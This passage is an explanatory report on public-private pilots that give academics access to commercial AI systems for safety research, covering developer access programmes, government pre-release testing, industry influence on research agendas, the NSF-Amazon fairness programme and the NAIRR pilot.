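# Public-private pilot projects for independent academic research on the safety of AI systems

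## What a pilot is and who decides what

A public-private pilot project in AI safety research is a time-limited trial arrangement for studying the safety of a commercial AI system. The company that built the system (the developer) supplies something researchers cannot get elsewhere, such as access to the model, computing time, data or legal permission. A funding agency or similar body supplies money or expert review of proposals, and academics do the research. The partners run a pilot to learn whether the arrangement should continue or grow.

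Most of the systems in question are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. Safety researchers study many questions about them, such as whether a chatbot gives usable instructions for making a poison, whether it encourages a distressed user to self-harm, or whether an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) does things its operator didn't ask for. Universities employ many people with the skills to answer such questions, but they often cannot do so without outside help.

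### Why academics cannot simply test the system themselves

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. A researcher who has the weights can run the model on her own computers, inspect the values it computes while producing an answer, and alter it to see what changes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private. Outsiders use these models through a company's chat window or through its API, which lets a researcher's program send text and receive replies.

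To use the interface, a researcher must accept the company's terms of use, but a safety test can look exactly like abuse. For example, testing whether a model will explain how to make a poison requires asking it to. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, reviewed six developers' practices and interviewed researchers, with support from the Mozilla Foundation. They found that companies enforcing their terms might suspend or close the accounts of people testing models for faults, and that few companies had an adequate appeals process. Their evidence dates from the spring and summer of 2024, so it is more useful for understanding how the problem arose than for establishing any company's current terms.

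Price is another obstacle. Suppose a team writes 300 dangerous requests, phrases each in 10 ways and sends every version 10 times because a model's replies vary between attempts. At an assumed five cents each, the 30,000 replies would cost $1,500, or $3,000 if the team compares two models. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of large AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, reports that Anthropic usually gives safety researchers $1,000 in model credits (prepaid use of its models) and that OpenAI gives up to $1,000.

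The system may also change during the study. A developer can update a model or a filter attached to it, so that a second team repeating the test measures a different system. Harrington and Vermeulen found that in 2024 most developers did not document their versions clearly enough, or keep them stable enough, for reproducible research. A model can also become unavailable for reasons outside the developer's control. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release in June 2026, citing national security. A doctoral student who had just begun an experiment on that model would have had to stop.

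Academics do a good deal of useful research on the many models whose weights are public. But a finding about an open model does not necessarily apply to a closed one with different training and filters, and many people use the closed products. Public weights also come without any record of how people use the system.

### What different levels of access can answer

Black-box access means that a researcher can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. A researcher with this access can measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous instructions when a user disguises the request as a scene in a novel, by sending such requests and counting the replies that comply. But the researcher cannot tell whether the refusals came from the model's own training or from a separate filter that intercepted the exchange. The difference matters because a filter protects only the copies of the model it is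 attached to.

Deep access means access to anything beyond a model's inputs and outputs, such as its weights, its internal activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer), its training data, earlier versions or the company's monitoring records. A researcher with the weights can run the model without the filter and see whether it still refuses. She cannot learn from the weights whether people who talk to the chatbot every day for a year become lonelier, because weights contain nothing about users. Even conversation records contain only what people typed, so she would need to follow the people themselves.

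Some kinds of access fall between the two levels. In 2024, many developers already let customers fine-tune a model, that is, train it further on their own examples. Yet Harrington and Vermeulen report that researchers often had no access to the base model (the model before the developer trains it to behave as intended) or to the filters and moderation systems. The Future of Life Institute defines deep access broadly to include employee-level permissions, early access to unreleased models, versions without safety measures, fine-tuning rights and computing resources. By that definition, someone who can only send prompts to an unreleased model has deep access, even though they see no more of its internals than a customer does. It is therefore worth asking which of these things researchers get when a project advertises deep access.

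### How much developers offer now

One indicator in the Institute's index, "Supporting External Safety Research", covers mentoring, funding and deep model access. The table below condenses the indicator's entries from the latest edition, which appeared in July 2026 and covers evidence up to 3 June. MATS is a training programme that pairs newcomers to safety research with experienced mentors.

| Company | Mentoring | Money or credits | Deep access |
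|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Own four-month fellowship; mentors at MATS | Usually $1,000 in credits | A very limited number of pre-release testing partners |
| OpenAI | Mentors at MATS | $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute created; up to $1,000 in credits | Trusted third-party assessors |
| Google DeepMind | Mentors at MATS | Fund of $5–15 million a year | Possible for recipients of the fund, by agreement |
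| Meta | None found | None found | Pre-release access for external evaluators of its Muse Spark model |
| xAI | None found | None found | None found |
| DeepSeek | None found | None found | Public weights, including snapshots from the middle of training |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | None found | None found | Public weights |

Anthropic and OpenAI offer mentors and funding but reserve deep access for a few chosen testers. Companies that publish their model weights make the model available to everyone but don't offer funding. Google DeepMind comes closest to combining funding and deep access, but recipients of its fund only "may" receive access. The Institute took the size of that fund from a third-party grants website, not from a company document. Academics who need both funding and deep access to a closed model have no standard place to apply.

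The entries are limited as evidence because the Institute relies on public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered, and it cannot verify what companies tell it. The reviewers grade outside research only as part of a domain called existential safety, where it is one of four indicators with no fixed weight. The highest grade in that domain was D+, for Anthropic and OpenAI.

The 2026 entries list more access and support for outside researchers than the previous summer's in some respects and less in others. The Future of Life Institute's *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers*, part of the July 2025 edition, listed mentors but no fund for Google DeepMind. It also reported that Anthropic had recently given employee-level access to one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and counted Meta as open because the weights of its frontier model (its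 most capable one) were public. The 2026 entries include neither Greenblatt's access nor Meta's public weights. This may partly reflect what the compilers chose to record, but the difference for Meta is large, because an academic could download the model in 2025, while the 2026 entry covers only selected evaluators.

### The parties and the four decisions

A pilot is one way to fill this gap, and it usually has four kinds of participant. The developer owns the system. The funding agency is a public body that awards research money, normally after merit review, where outside experts score proposals against published criteria. An administrator may run the calls for proposals, the contracts and the payments for whoever funds the programme. The university employs the researchers and signs agreements on their behalf. One organisation can fill two of these roles, and a government-run fund can replace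 the agency.

To judge how independent the research is, we need to know who pays, who selects the studies, who decides what access researchers get and who controls the results. A list of participants does not tell us much about this.

Funders can contribute cash, computing time, staff time or model credits. A university can use cash to study any model, while credits limit the work to the donor's products. Selection includes listing the eligible topics, scoring the proposals and holding any veto afterwards. A company may therefore influence selection by writing the call for proposals, even if it has no seat on the review panel.

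The terms of access specify which model and version the researchers can use, whether its filters are on, how long access lasts, and what happens if the model changes during the project. For the results, the usual issue is pre-publication review, which is a company's right to read a manuscript before it is published and ask for changes, deletions or delay. Control over the underlying data also matters, because other scientists need the data to check the work.

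Control over one decision can undermine a safeguard on another. If an agency pays for everything and selects ten projects by merit review, but the developer decides which of the ten get the model weights, the developer in effect makes a second selection. Similarly, researchers may be free to publish whatever they like but need the company's goodwill to continue their work after the pilot ends. That dependence can influence what they write even if nobody threatens them.

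Harrington and Vermeulen use auditing terms to distinguish "second party" research, which a developer authorises and facilitates, from "third party" research, which is fully independent of the developer. A pilot fits neither category neatly, because the academics have their own employer and often a public grant but need the developer's permission to do the work.

### How government testing differs

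Governments also examine commercial models, under agreements that are easily mistaken for research pilots. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this work. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement by NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute. By May 2026 CAISI had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers.

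By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers supply versions with weaker safety guardrails, and the newer agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The aim is to assess national security risks before the models are released to the public. This is official work, so the government's needs determine the questions, and scientists can't check or build on results that are classified.

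The distinction is not completely clear, because the 2024 agreements also provide for joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. But the collaboration NIST announced is between an agency and two companies, with no stated role for universities in choosing the questions or publishing the answers. Harrington and Vermeulen argue that no single body, including an AI safety institute, can handle all external research, because it would become a bottleneck and lack the necessary range of expertise. There is some support for their argument in the fact that just over forty evaluations cannot cover many of the open questions, especially those about ordinary users that are unrelated to national security.

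### How a company can influence research without altering a result

A company can shape what the public learns from a research programme even if every published result is accurate. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen, with examples from tobacco, soft drinks, medicine and social media.

A sponsor can often steer research in its favour just by choosing the topic. Coca-Cola funded extensive research into the link between inactivity and obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research into asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. Both links are real, but the work drew attention away from the sponsor's product. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial distraction", and argue that technology companies have used it to shift research from the design of their products to the behaviour of users. An AI developer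 could do the same by funding studies of people who misuse chatbots, but none on whether chatbot design makes people dependent.

Companies can also choose which researchers to fund. Scientists disagree in good faith about methods, and some methods are more likely than others to produce the answer a sponsor wants. In "industrial selection", a company funds scientists who already use those methods and does not interfere with their work. Manufacturers of drugs for irregular heartbeat, for example, funded and promoted only scientists whose methods tended to find the drugs safe and effective. The funding helped many of them become prominent in their field. Prominent scientists often edit journals and review other people's papers, so the effect can outlast the grant.

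Companies can also steer findings by controlling what researchers have access to. Social media companies that share data typically require researchers to delete any post that the company has removed. The companies cite privacy, but researchers who follow the rule will underestimate how much harmful material was on the platform. Facebook's collaborations with academics raise the same problem on a larger scale. An AI developer could get a similar effect by letting researchers test only the version of a model with all its filters in place.

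The company also gains in reputation when it announces the partnership, whatever the results of the research. In a "performative collaboration", it wants the association with respected universities more than it wants the findings, much as a polluter might publicise a small environmental project. The research may still be excellent, but a company with this motive has reason to prefer a project that looks good over one that addresses hard questions.

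How much of this happens in AI is hard to say. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue from cases in a perspective article, and most of their technology cases concern social media. For AI models, Harrington and Vermeulen found in 2024 that developers acted as gatekeepers and could therefore favour research that suited their own priorities or threatened them less commercially. The finding does not show that any developer did so. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want to end cooperation with industry, since it gives academics data they could not otherwise obtain.

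If a company can block studies of its model, someone who reads every published paper can still get too favourable a picture of the model, even if all the papers are accurate. Suppose academics propose 20 studies, and 8 of them would find a serious flaw. If all 20 are carried out and published, 40% report a flaw. If the company blocks 4 of those 8, only 4 of the remaining 16 report one, or 25%.

In general, if *F* of *N* proposed studies would find a flaw and the company blocks a share *b* of those, the visible rate is (1 − *b*)*F* / (*N* − *bF*). Blocking three quarters of the 8 studies that would find a flaw lowers the rate to 2 out of 14, about 14%. A company cannot know in advance exactly which studies will go badly for it, and if it blocked 4 of the 20 at random, the rate would stay at 40% on average. But even a rough guess can lower the rate. If 3 of the 4 blocked studies would have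 found a flaw, 5 of the remaining 16 do, and the rate is 31%. The published record is just as skewed if the company refused those 4 studies for sound security reasons.

Readers see 16 papers, 4 of which report a flaw, whether the company vetoes the other studies at the proposal stage, withholds the access they need, or lets them run and then blocks publication of the results.

Readers can correct for some of this if they know how many studies are missing. Suppose the pilot's administrator reports that the company refused 4 of 20 proposals. Anywhere from none to all 4 of the refused studies might have found a flaw, so the true rate is between 4 and 8 out of 20, or 20% to 40%. This range is wide, but it shows that the published rate of 25% may be too low. The count would still miss proposals that researchers never wrote because they expected a refusal.

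## The National Science Foundation and Amazon

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science, and Amazon began jointly funding research on fairness in AI. Fairness here means, roughly, that a system works as well for one group of people as for another. A speech recogniser that often misunderstands people with a regional accent is unfair, as is hiring software that marks down women's applications. The Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon issued three calls for proposals and funded 34 projects. NSF wrote detailed rules to keep Amazon out of the choice of projects, but the rules did much less to open Amazon's own systems to study.

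### The money and the awards

NSF and Amazon each committed up to $10 million over three years, according to *Amazon and NSF collaborate to accelerate fairness in AI research* (2019) by Prem Natarajan, then a vice president in the Amazon division that makes the voice assistant Alexa. In the first solicitation (the public call for proposals), NSF (2019) offered $7.6 million for six to nine projects, each receiving between $750,000 and $1.25 million for up to three years. The solicitation mentions only "partial funding" from Amazon. The company contributed half of the $7.6 million, according to *Amazon’s Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows*, a Seattle Times report reprinted by Government Technology.

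NSF announced the first ten awards in March 2020 (CCC Blog, Computing Community Consortium) and eleven more in 2021. For the third call, NSF (2021) again planned to spend $7.6 million but lowered the range to between $600,000 and $1 million per project. NSF (2022) then announced 13 awards worth up to $9.5 million, an average of about $730,000.

Many of the individual awards look smaller than the $600,000 minimum. Amazon Science's announcement of the third round lists five projects at about $393,000 each. This is probably because NSF's published award budgets leave out Amazon's contribution, as NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* explains. If Amazon's list uses the same figures, NSF's portion of the first eleven projects comes to $5.1 million. That is more than half of the maximum for all 13, so Amazon would have paid the smaller part of the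 third round. In any case, NSF's database shows only NSF's funding for each project.

### From call to award

In the first round, each team sent NSF a letter of intent with a one-page synopsis, which helped NSF find suitable reviewers. The full proposal was due about six weeks later and had to explain what was new about the research, how the team would try it out in real systems and how they would measure success. An NSF programme officer and, usually, three to ten outside experts assessed each proposal on its scientific merit, its benefit to society and three criteria specific to the programme. The officer then recommended to a division director which proposals to fund.

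Amazon could not take part in this review, observe it or receive any proposal. NSF told the company only how many proposals arrived, how many organisations sent them and how many fell into each rating category. By the third call, NSF also barred anyone from taking part as an Amazon employee or consultant, though a professor who consulted for the company could apply as a professor.

Amazon became directly involved once NSF had chosen the projects. Each team had submitted a single budget without knowing who would pay for which part. NSF and Amazon then told the successful teams how they would split the cost and asked for revised budgets. To help Amazon process its payments, NSF gave it the investigators' names, email addresses and institutions, and the amounts requested from NSF. A successful team then had both a grant from NSF and a contract or gift from Amazon.

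Little of the Amazon arrangement is visible to outsiders. Each funder managed its own agreements at its own discretion, and the solicitations include no procedure for a selected team that cannot agree terms with Amazon. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* reported researchers' early concern that Amazon would be able to review the budget and negotiate terms before signing. Although Amazon had no vote on proposals, it could have put pressure on a project at this point. The published rules and award lists give no sign that it did, but such pressure would not appear in them.

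It is also unclear who drafted the list of topics. NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* says that the agency and Amazon began talking more than a year before the article appeared, because both saw a problem they could work on together. The solicitation presents the programme's goals as shared. Amazon therefore helped to shape the programme in some way before researchers could apply, even if NSF did all the drafting. The topics were broad and included transparency, accountability, harmful bias and ways to reduce it, and researchers could propose others.

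### Amazon's rights in the results

Amazon could require teams to write reports in its own format and to attend calls, meetings or site visits. NSF told teams not to give Amazon confidential information and did not share its own project reports with the company. Under the first call, each team also had to send a senior member to two meetings a year, one in Seattle. NSF spokesman Robert Margetta told the Seattle Times that Amazon would host the Seattle meeting.

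Teams had to release their code under a permissive open-source licence, which lets anyone build it into a closed commercial product. The rules excluded the GNU General Public License unless both funders agreed to an exception. Under that licence, anyone who distributes a modified version of a program must make its source code available on the same terms. The restriction made the software easier to use for Amazon, but also for its competitors.

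A team could apply for a patent on an invention. However, it had to give both NSF and Amazon a free, worldwide licence that they could extend to others, while competitors had no right to such a licence. Margetta said that Amazon received the same rights as the government and that applicants knew about them from the start.

Teams had to publish all results, data and software promptly, and could delay only to file a patent application. Neither the 2019 nor the 2021 solicitation gave Amazon a right to review the research before publication, but confirming that it had no such right would also require seeing the agreements it signed with the teams.

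### Funding research without opening a system

Amazon helped fund research on the safety of AI through this programme, but the rules did not entitle anyone to examine an Amazon model, its training data or records of how customers used it. Under the 2019 rules, Amazon "may provide" teams with software, computing infrastructure or other support, which teams were free to decline. By 2021, NSF wrote only that Amazon might refer teams to tools that were already public. Amazon's staff could advise a project if the researchers agreed, and could offer internships to students.

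NSF had hoped for more than money. It argued that researchers would reach better conclusions about AI if they had more information and data on how companies build and use it, and noted that many companies have large datasets and a great deal of computing power. However, the solicitations did not require Amazon to share any of this.

In the same period, Amazon disputed a study of Rekognition, its facial-recognition product. Deborah Raji of the University of Toronto and Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab had found that Rekognition was worse than IBM's and Microsoft's products at identifying the gender of women and people with darker skin, as Government Technology reported. Amazon criticised their methods and objected that they had not tested a more recent version. A fairness grant might have paid for a second study, but it would not have entitled the researchers to the version Amazon thought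 they should test, or to the training data that might have explained the errors.

### Two of the projects

Mark Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues at the University of Illinois planned to study how speech recognition could work for people with regional accents, second-language accents and severe disabilities. Amazon Science lists the project at $500,000. The team would use black-box tests to measure how useful a recogniser is to different groups, and "glass-box" tests to find the speech sounds in a dialect that cause errors. It would also develop training methods meant to guarantee equal performance for every group in the data. The recordings would come from podcasts and the internet, and the team would assign speakers to a group only if they had described themselves as members.

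The other project, led by Trent Buskirk at Bowling Green State University, concerned the risk scores that juvenile justice systems use to estimate whether a young person will offend again. Officials consult these scores when deciding, for example, whether to send a young person to a community programme or a correctional centre. Families often cannot tell why a child received their score. The researchers planned to generate explanations automatically and test whether these helped young people and officials understand the scores. They also planned to use real juvenile justice data to check whether the scores worked equally well for different groups, such as boys and girls.

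Neither project summary names a commercial product to be studied. The Illinois team planned to develop tests that others could run on their own recognisers, possibly including commercial ones. The Bowling Green team planned to examine scores in actual use, but the summary does not identify who supplied the scoring system. Both summaries describe only plans, so readers looking for results need the teams' papers and the public outcomes reports that NSF required within 120 days of a grant's end.

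### Benkler's objection and the replies

Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, criticised this kind of arrangement in *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*, published in *Nature* soon after the programme began (Benkler, 2019). He accepted that companies had an essential contribution to make to the future of AI, but objected that they had gained the power to frame research on how their own systems affect society and on how to judge those effects morally. He wanted public money and peer review for this work, and doubted that industry funding could fill the gap without corrupting the process.

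According to AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019), Benkler also proposed that governments require companies to place data in protected databases. Publicly funded researchers would get access if they were suitably insulated from the companies.

Nicholas Weber, who studied research funding at the University of Washington, described a more practical problem to the Seattle Times. Researchers who refused Amazon's money to avoid a conflict of interest might have to forgo the federal programme best suited to their work. They could not avoid this under the rules, because NSF and Amazon intended to fund every selected project jointly. His colleague Bill Howe welcomed the programme as the first funding specifically for fairness in AI, a field that needed the money.

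NSF replied to Benkler in an email to AIwire, arguing that partnerships with companies give university researchers real-world problems to work on and that the work would also benefit other agencies and companies. It also pointed to its safeguards: Amazon had no role in selecting proposals, the results would be open, and Amazon's researchers could advise a project only at the team's request or with its consent. Before Benkler's article appeared, Amazon's Natarajan had written that fairness was critical to keeping customers' trust, that Amazon needed to work closely with academics to achieve it, and that NSF would choose the awards independently.

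### Testing the objection

NSF's reply is strong on selection and publication. Amazon could not pick scientists whose methods suited it, and the solicitations gave it no power to suppress an unwelcome result. But Benkler worried mainly about who frames the research questions, and a company can influence those questions before anyone submits a proposal.

The call itself contains some evidence of a narrow frame. Projects had to show "computational innovation", and the stated goal was trustworthy AI that people would readily accept. A team that wanted to ask whether the police should use facial recognition at all would have been a poor fit, as would one that only wanted to measure the error rates of products already on sale. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), a study of technology companies' ties to academics, associates this preference for technical solutions with the companies' own view of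 social problems. But NSF's computer science directorate helped run the programme and would probably have asked for computer science anyway, so we cannot tell from the call how much of the emphasis was due to Amazon.

Some of the awards were close to Amazon's business, including one for a Columbia University project on fair algorithms for auctions, pricing and marketing. A Carnegie Mellon team planned to address variations in speech that cause trouble for smart speakers, according to CMKL University's *CMU Researchers Win NSF-Amazon Fairness in AI Awards* (2021). Many others, such as the work on juvenile justice, refugee resettlement and hospital care, had no obvious value to a retailer. This selection looks more like the work of expert reviewers than of a company choosing research for its own use.

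None of the 24 entries in NSF's lists for 2021 and 2022 mentions testing a specific product from Amazon or any other company. The entries are short, so some teams may have tested commercial systems without saying so there. A likely candidate is a project to organise crowds to look for bias in AI systems, which NSF (2021) describes in a single line.

There is little evidence here that Amazon bought favourable findings. The programme's more serious weakness is that it paid for fairer methods but gave researchers no new right to check the company's systems. Amazon's maximum contribution averaged about $3.3 million a year, or 0.04% of NSF's annual budget of roughly $8.1 billion. That money mattered to a small field, particularly when the government was proposing to cut NSF's budget by more than $1 billion. But NSF had other sources of money, while only Amazon could give researchers access to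 its systems. Under Benkler's proposal, the public would instead have paid for the research and the companies would have supplied the data.

### How the programme ended

NSF and Amazon announced calls for 2019, 2020 and 2021, and the awards from the third call came in 2022. NSF now lists the programme as archived, without giving a reason or an end date. The programme seems to have ended as planned, since the original commitment was for three years.

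NSF wanted to learn from the programme how to design better partnerships with companies. The archived page and the 2022 award announcement contain no evaluation of whether it did. To learn from the programme before later ventures such as the National AI Research Resource pilot, NSF would have needed to know how many researchers did not apply because of Amazon's involvement, whether any selected team had trouble agreeing terms with the company, and how many projects tested a commercial system.

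## The National AI Research Resource pilot

In January 2024 NSF and ten other federal agencies launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot. It offers researchers and teachers at US institutions computing time, datasets, models, software and training. Many organisations contribute these resources, and researchers apply for a share. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* lists 25 companies, nonprofits and foundations as partners at the launch, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Amazon had given the fairness programme money but no access to its systems, whereas the NAIRR partners offered the use of computers and models, which is closer to what safety researchers lack. However, the largest contributions were computing power, and researchers got little more access to the closed models than a paying customer gets.

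### What the partners contributed

The chip maker Nvidia pledged $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing time on its DGX platform, according to FedScoop. OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in model credits for research on safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society. It also pledged up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts for applied research and teaching at historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Anthropic offered ten climate change researchers API access to its Claude model, so its original contribution was not meant for testing Claude's safety.

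At the five cents a reply assumed earlier, a million dollars in credits would buy 20 million replies, enough for more than 600 black-box experiments of 30,000 replies each. Researchers can use Nvidia's computing time to study the inner workings of models with public weights, but not of closed models.

Contributions can also stop. Dahan (2026), who was then working in the pilot's coordination office, described the resources available in January 2026 in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*. OpenAI and Anthropic were still among the model providers, but three of the six commercial cloud providers on her list (Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud) were "on pause". She gave no reason for the pauses. Researchers could still apply for time on many federally supported machines, including two with more than 450 of Nvidia's H100 chips each.

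### From proposal to first use

Suppose a team at a US university wants to test whether a commercial chatbot gives dangerous medical advice more often in Vietnamese than in English. The topic is eligible because Dahan's examples of suitable projects include testing existing models for security and trust. Every member of the team must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, but only a few resources require citizenship.

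The team can apply at any time with a proposal of less than three pages. It uses about one page to explain its aim and method, and another to calculate what it needs. To ask 1,000 questions in two languages, ten times each, the team would request enough credits for 20,000 replies. It must also show that it has the right experience and can start at once. The pilot allocates resources rather than research grants, so the team needs another source of money for salaries.

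At least two reviewers assess each proposal, in rounds held about once a month. They consider whether the project fits the pilot's focus areas, whether the method is feasible, whether the team is ready and whether it needs the resources it requested. These criteria favour teams that have already tried a small version of their experiment. For teams that have not, the pilot now offers start-up allocations of up to three months on a single resource, with a decision within two weeks.

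A matching committee then decides which resources each successful proposal will get. Every organisation that provides resources has a representative on the committee, so representatives of the company whose chatbot a team wants to test, and of its competitors, take part in deciding what the team receives. In the fairness programme, by contrast, Amazon could not see any of the proposals.

Dahan mentions neither a company veto nor a rule against one. The committee may change the amount or type of resource because the reviewers suggest it or because supply is limited. If the committee gave our team time on a federal supercomputer instead of OpenAI credits, the team could not tell from the award whether OpenAI had run out of credits or did not want the study. To rule out the second explanation, the pilot would have to publish how many approved projects a company declined to supply, and why.

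Applicants who request only government-funded resources can ask the pilot to hide their proposal from the non-government partners. This protects a team that studies an open model on a federal machine, but it doesn't help one that needs access to a company's chatbot.

The team hears the result within three months and then spends one to three weeks setting up its access with the provider. The three-month wait matters for research on commercial models, because the developer may replace the model before the team can use it. ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a national laboratory's copy of the 2024 call for proposals, gives an earlier decision date, the end of the month for requests that arrived by the 15th. The team must use its allocation within 12 months, report on its progress and make its research products openly available. The pilot's website names the lead researcher and describes the allocation.

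The open-results rule gives researchers more certainty about publication than the companies' own schemes do. The rules for testing are less clear, since neither the launch announcement nor Dahan's presentation mentions an exemption from a provider's ordinary terms of use. A team that plans to send a chatbot thousands of dangerous requests therefore cannot assume that a federal pilot award protects its account. For that, it would need a written promise from the company, known as a safe harbour.

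The pilot has a separate route for closer cooperation, called Deep Partnerships, in which a company works with researchers on selected projects. The topics, duration and expectations vary by partner. "Deep" refers to the collaboration and does not mean that researchers get a model's weights or training data. A company could offer these through Deep Partnerships, but researchers would have to check the individual opportunity.

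### How many projects, and how many on safety

In September 2025 NSF reported that 14 federal agencies and 28 companies and nonprofits supported the pilot, which had supplied more than 400 research teams. A year later NSF reported over 800 research projects and over 25 private-sector partners, counting nonprofits among them. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives a figure of about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. These totals count slightly different things, but they suggest that the pilot took on about as many projects in its latest year as in its first 20 months.

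NSF does not break down the 800 projects by subject or resource in these announcements, so we cannot tell from them how many concerned safety or how many tested a closed commercial model. The examples NSF chose in 2025 came from agriculture, drug discovery, cybersecurity and education.

The pilot's stated priorities have also broadened. At launch, NSF listed safe, secure and trustworthy AI first among the subjects it would support, which also included healthcare and the environment. By January 2026, the pilot had six research focus areas. One combined AI for scientific discovery with "interpretability, security and trust", and the others covered topics such as automation, simulation, sensitive data, open-source tools and workforce training. Safety projects still qualify, but they now compete with a great deal of research that uses AI as a tool.

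NSF could fill this gap because it already has the proposals, allocations and progress reports. It would only need to count the projects that tested a commercial model, name the type of access each had and link to the published results. Until it does, the pilot's growth is good evidence that academics want computing time and other resources, but it does little to show that they can now examine the companies' products.

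### From pilot to permanent service

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure, according to Government Executive (2026). NSF began looking for an organisation to run it four months before the pilot was due to expire. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) set deadlines of December for letters of intent and February 2026 for full proposals. On 1 September 2026, NSF announced an operations centre under the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

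The award is worth $35 million over five years. Bruch, who works for the San Diego centre, writes that the award covers the organisation, services and coordination that connect researchers with resources. The new centre will run a national portal, coordinate the providers, train and support users, and move suitable parts of the pilot into the long-term service. It will also set up a user forum and look for obstacles that keep researchers from using the resources.

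This secures the administration of NAIRR but not the companies' contributions. Neither NSF nor Bruch mentions any company committing to supply models for the next five years, and the paused cloud providers show that a partner can stay on the list while offering nothing new. NAIRR also has no law of its own yet. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish it formally, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

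### Applying to the companies directly

Researchers can also apply directly to developers. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program both give model credits, and each company decides who gets them. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the public terms of these and several other programmes as of December 2025. Both companies tied credits to a particular project, required researchers to reapply for more, and kept their usual usage policy in force.

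Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published terms on what researchers may do with their results. Researchers therefore cannot find out before applying whether either company expects to see their manuscripts, nor can outsiders who read the finished papers. Among the programmes that Adan and colleagues reviewed, only the Lacuna Fund, a charitable fund for datasets, published a requirement that data and results be public.

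Other company schemes provide seats, which are user accounts for a chat product. Anthropic, for example, announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for verified scientific research groups. A chemist can use one to analyse data or search the literature. Seats are much less useful for testing Claude itself, because a systematic test involves sending thousands of requests from a program. The total number of free seats is therefore a poor measure of support for safety research.

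### What happens after an award

*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examines what programmes like these tell researchers about the period between receiving access and being allowed to use it. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, had access through one of the programmes. On 19 September 2026 she saved the public pages of 15 access schemes. She included the ten that offered advanced models or computing for AI, named academic or nonprofit researchers as recipients, published their terms, and were open or had a future round. She excluded three whose deadlines had passed and two general cloud-credit schemes whose pages did not mention AI.

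The table shows her findings on two of her ten questions: how long access lasts, and whether the programme asks for or reports any measure of use or results.

| Programme | Run by | What researchers get | Stated duration | Measure of use or results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher Access Program | OpenAI | Credits | 365 days | None |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | OpenAI | Seats | Not stated | General figures on ChatGPT use in science |
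| External Researcher Access Program | Anthropic | Credits | Not stated | None |
| Claude Team Plan for Scientists | Anthropic | Seats | 365 days | None |
| AI for Science | Anthropic | Credits | Not stated | None |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Anthropic | Mixed | 365 days, or about 182 for high-risk work | None |
| NAIRR pilot | NSF | Computing time | Not stated | None |
| Claude API Credit Award | University of Toronto | Credits | 365 days | Yes |
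| AI Computing Access Program | Connecticut AI Alliance | Credits | Not stated | Yes |
| Google Cloud Credit Grants | Stanford University | Credits | Not stated | None |

Six of the ten programmes did not state a duration, and seven had no measure of use or results. Lavinda did not accept the number of awards as a measure, since an award may go unused. The count of seven, if anything, favours the companies. It excludes OpenAI's academic scheme only because OpenAI publishes general figures on how scientists use ChatGPT, which do not describe the people in the scheme. Only two operators, a university and a state alliance, asked their own recipients about results.

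Across all ten programmes, Lavinda found three hidden requirements that a researcher could meet only with the university's help, fewer than she had expected. The eligibility rules were usually clear, with nine programmes stating at least one condition, but the rules that applied after admission were not. Depending on how one reads the programmes' pages, five to seven did not say who is responsible for misuse or for additional team members, and eight or nine did not make clear that a researcher could begin the intended work without further approval from the university.

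The ranges come from her method. Two separate "model-assisted" passes, meaning that an AI model helped with the coding, went through the saved pages with the same written instructions. Neither pass had access to the other's answers. Lavinda then measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of programmes on which the passes agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each pass's labels had been assigned at random in the same proportions. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The kappa for duration was 1. The passes agreed on whether researchers needed further approval for only five of ten programmes. Based on her published labels, the agreement expected by chance is 31%, so the kappa is (0.50 − 0.31) / (1 −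 0.31), or about 0.28.

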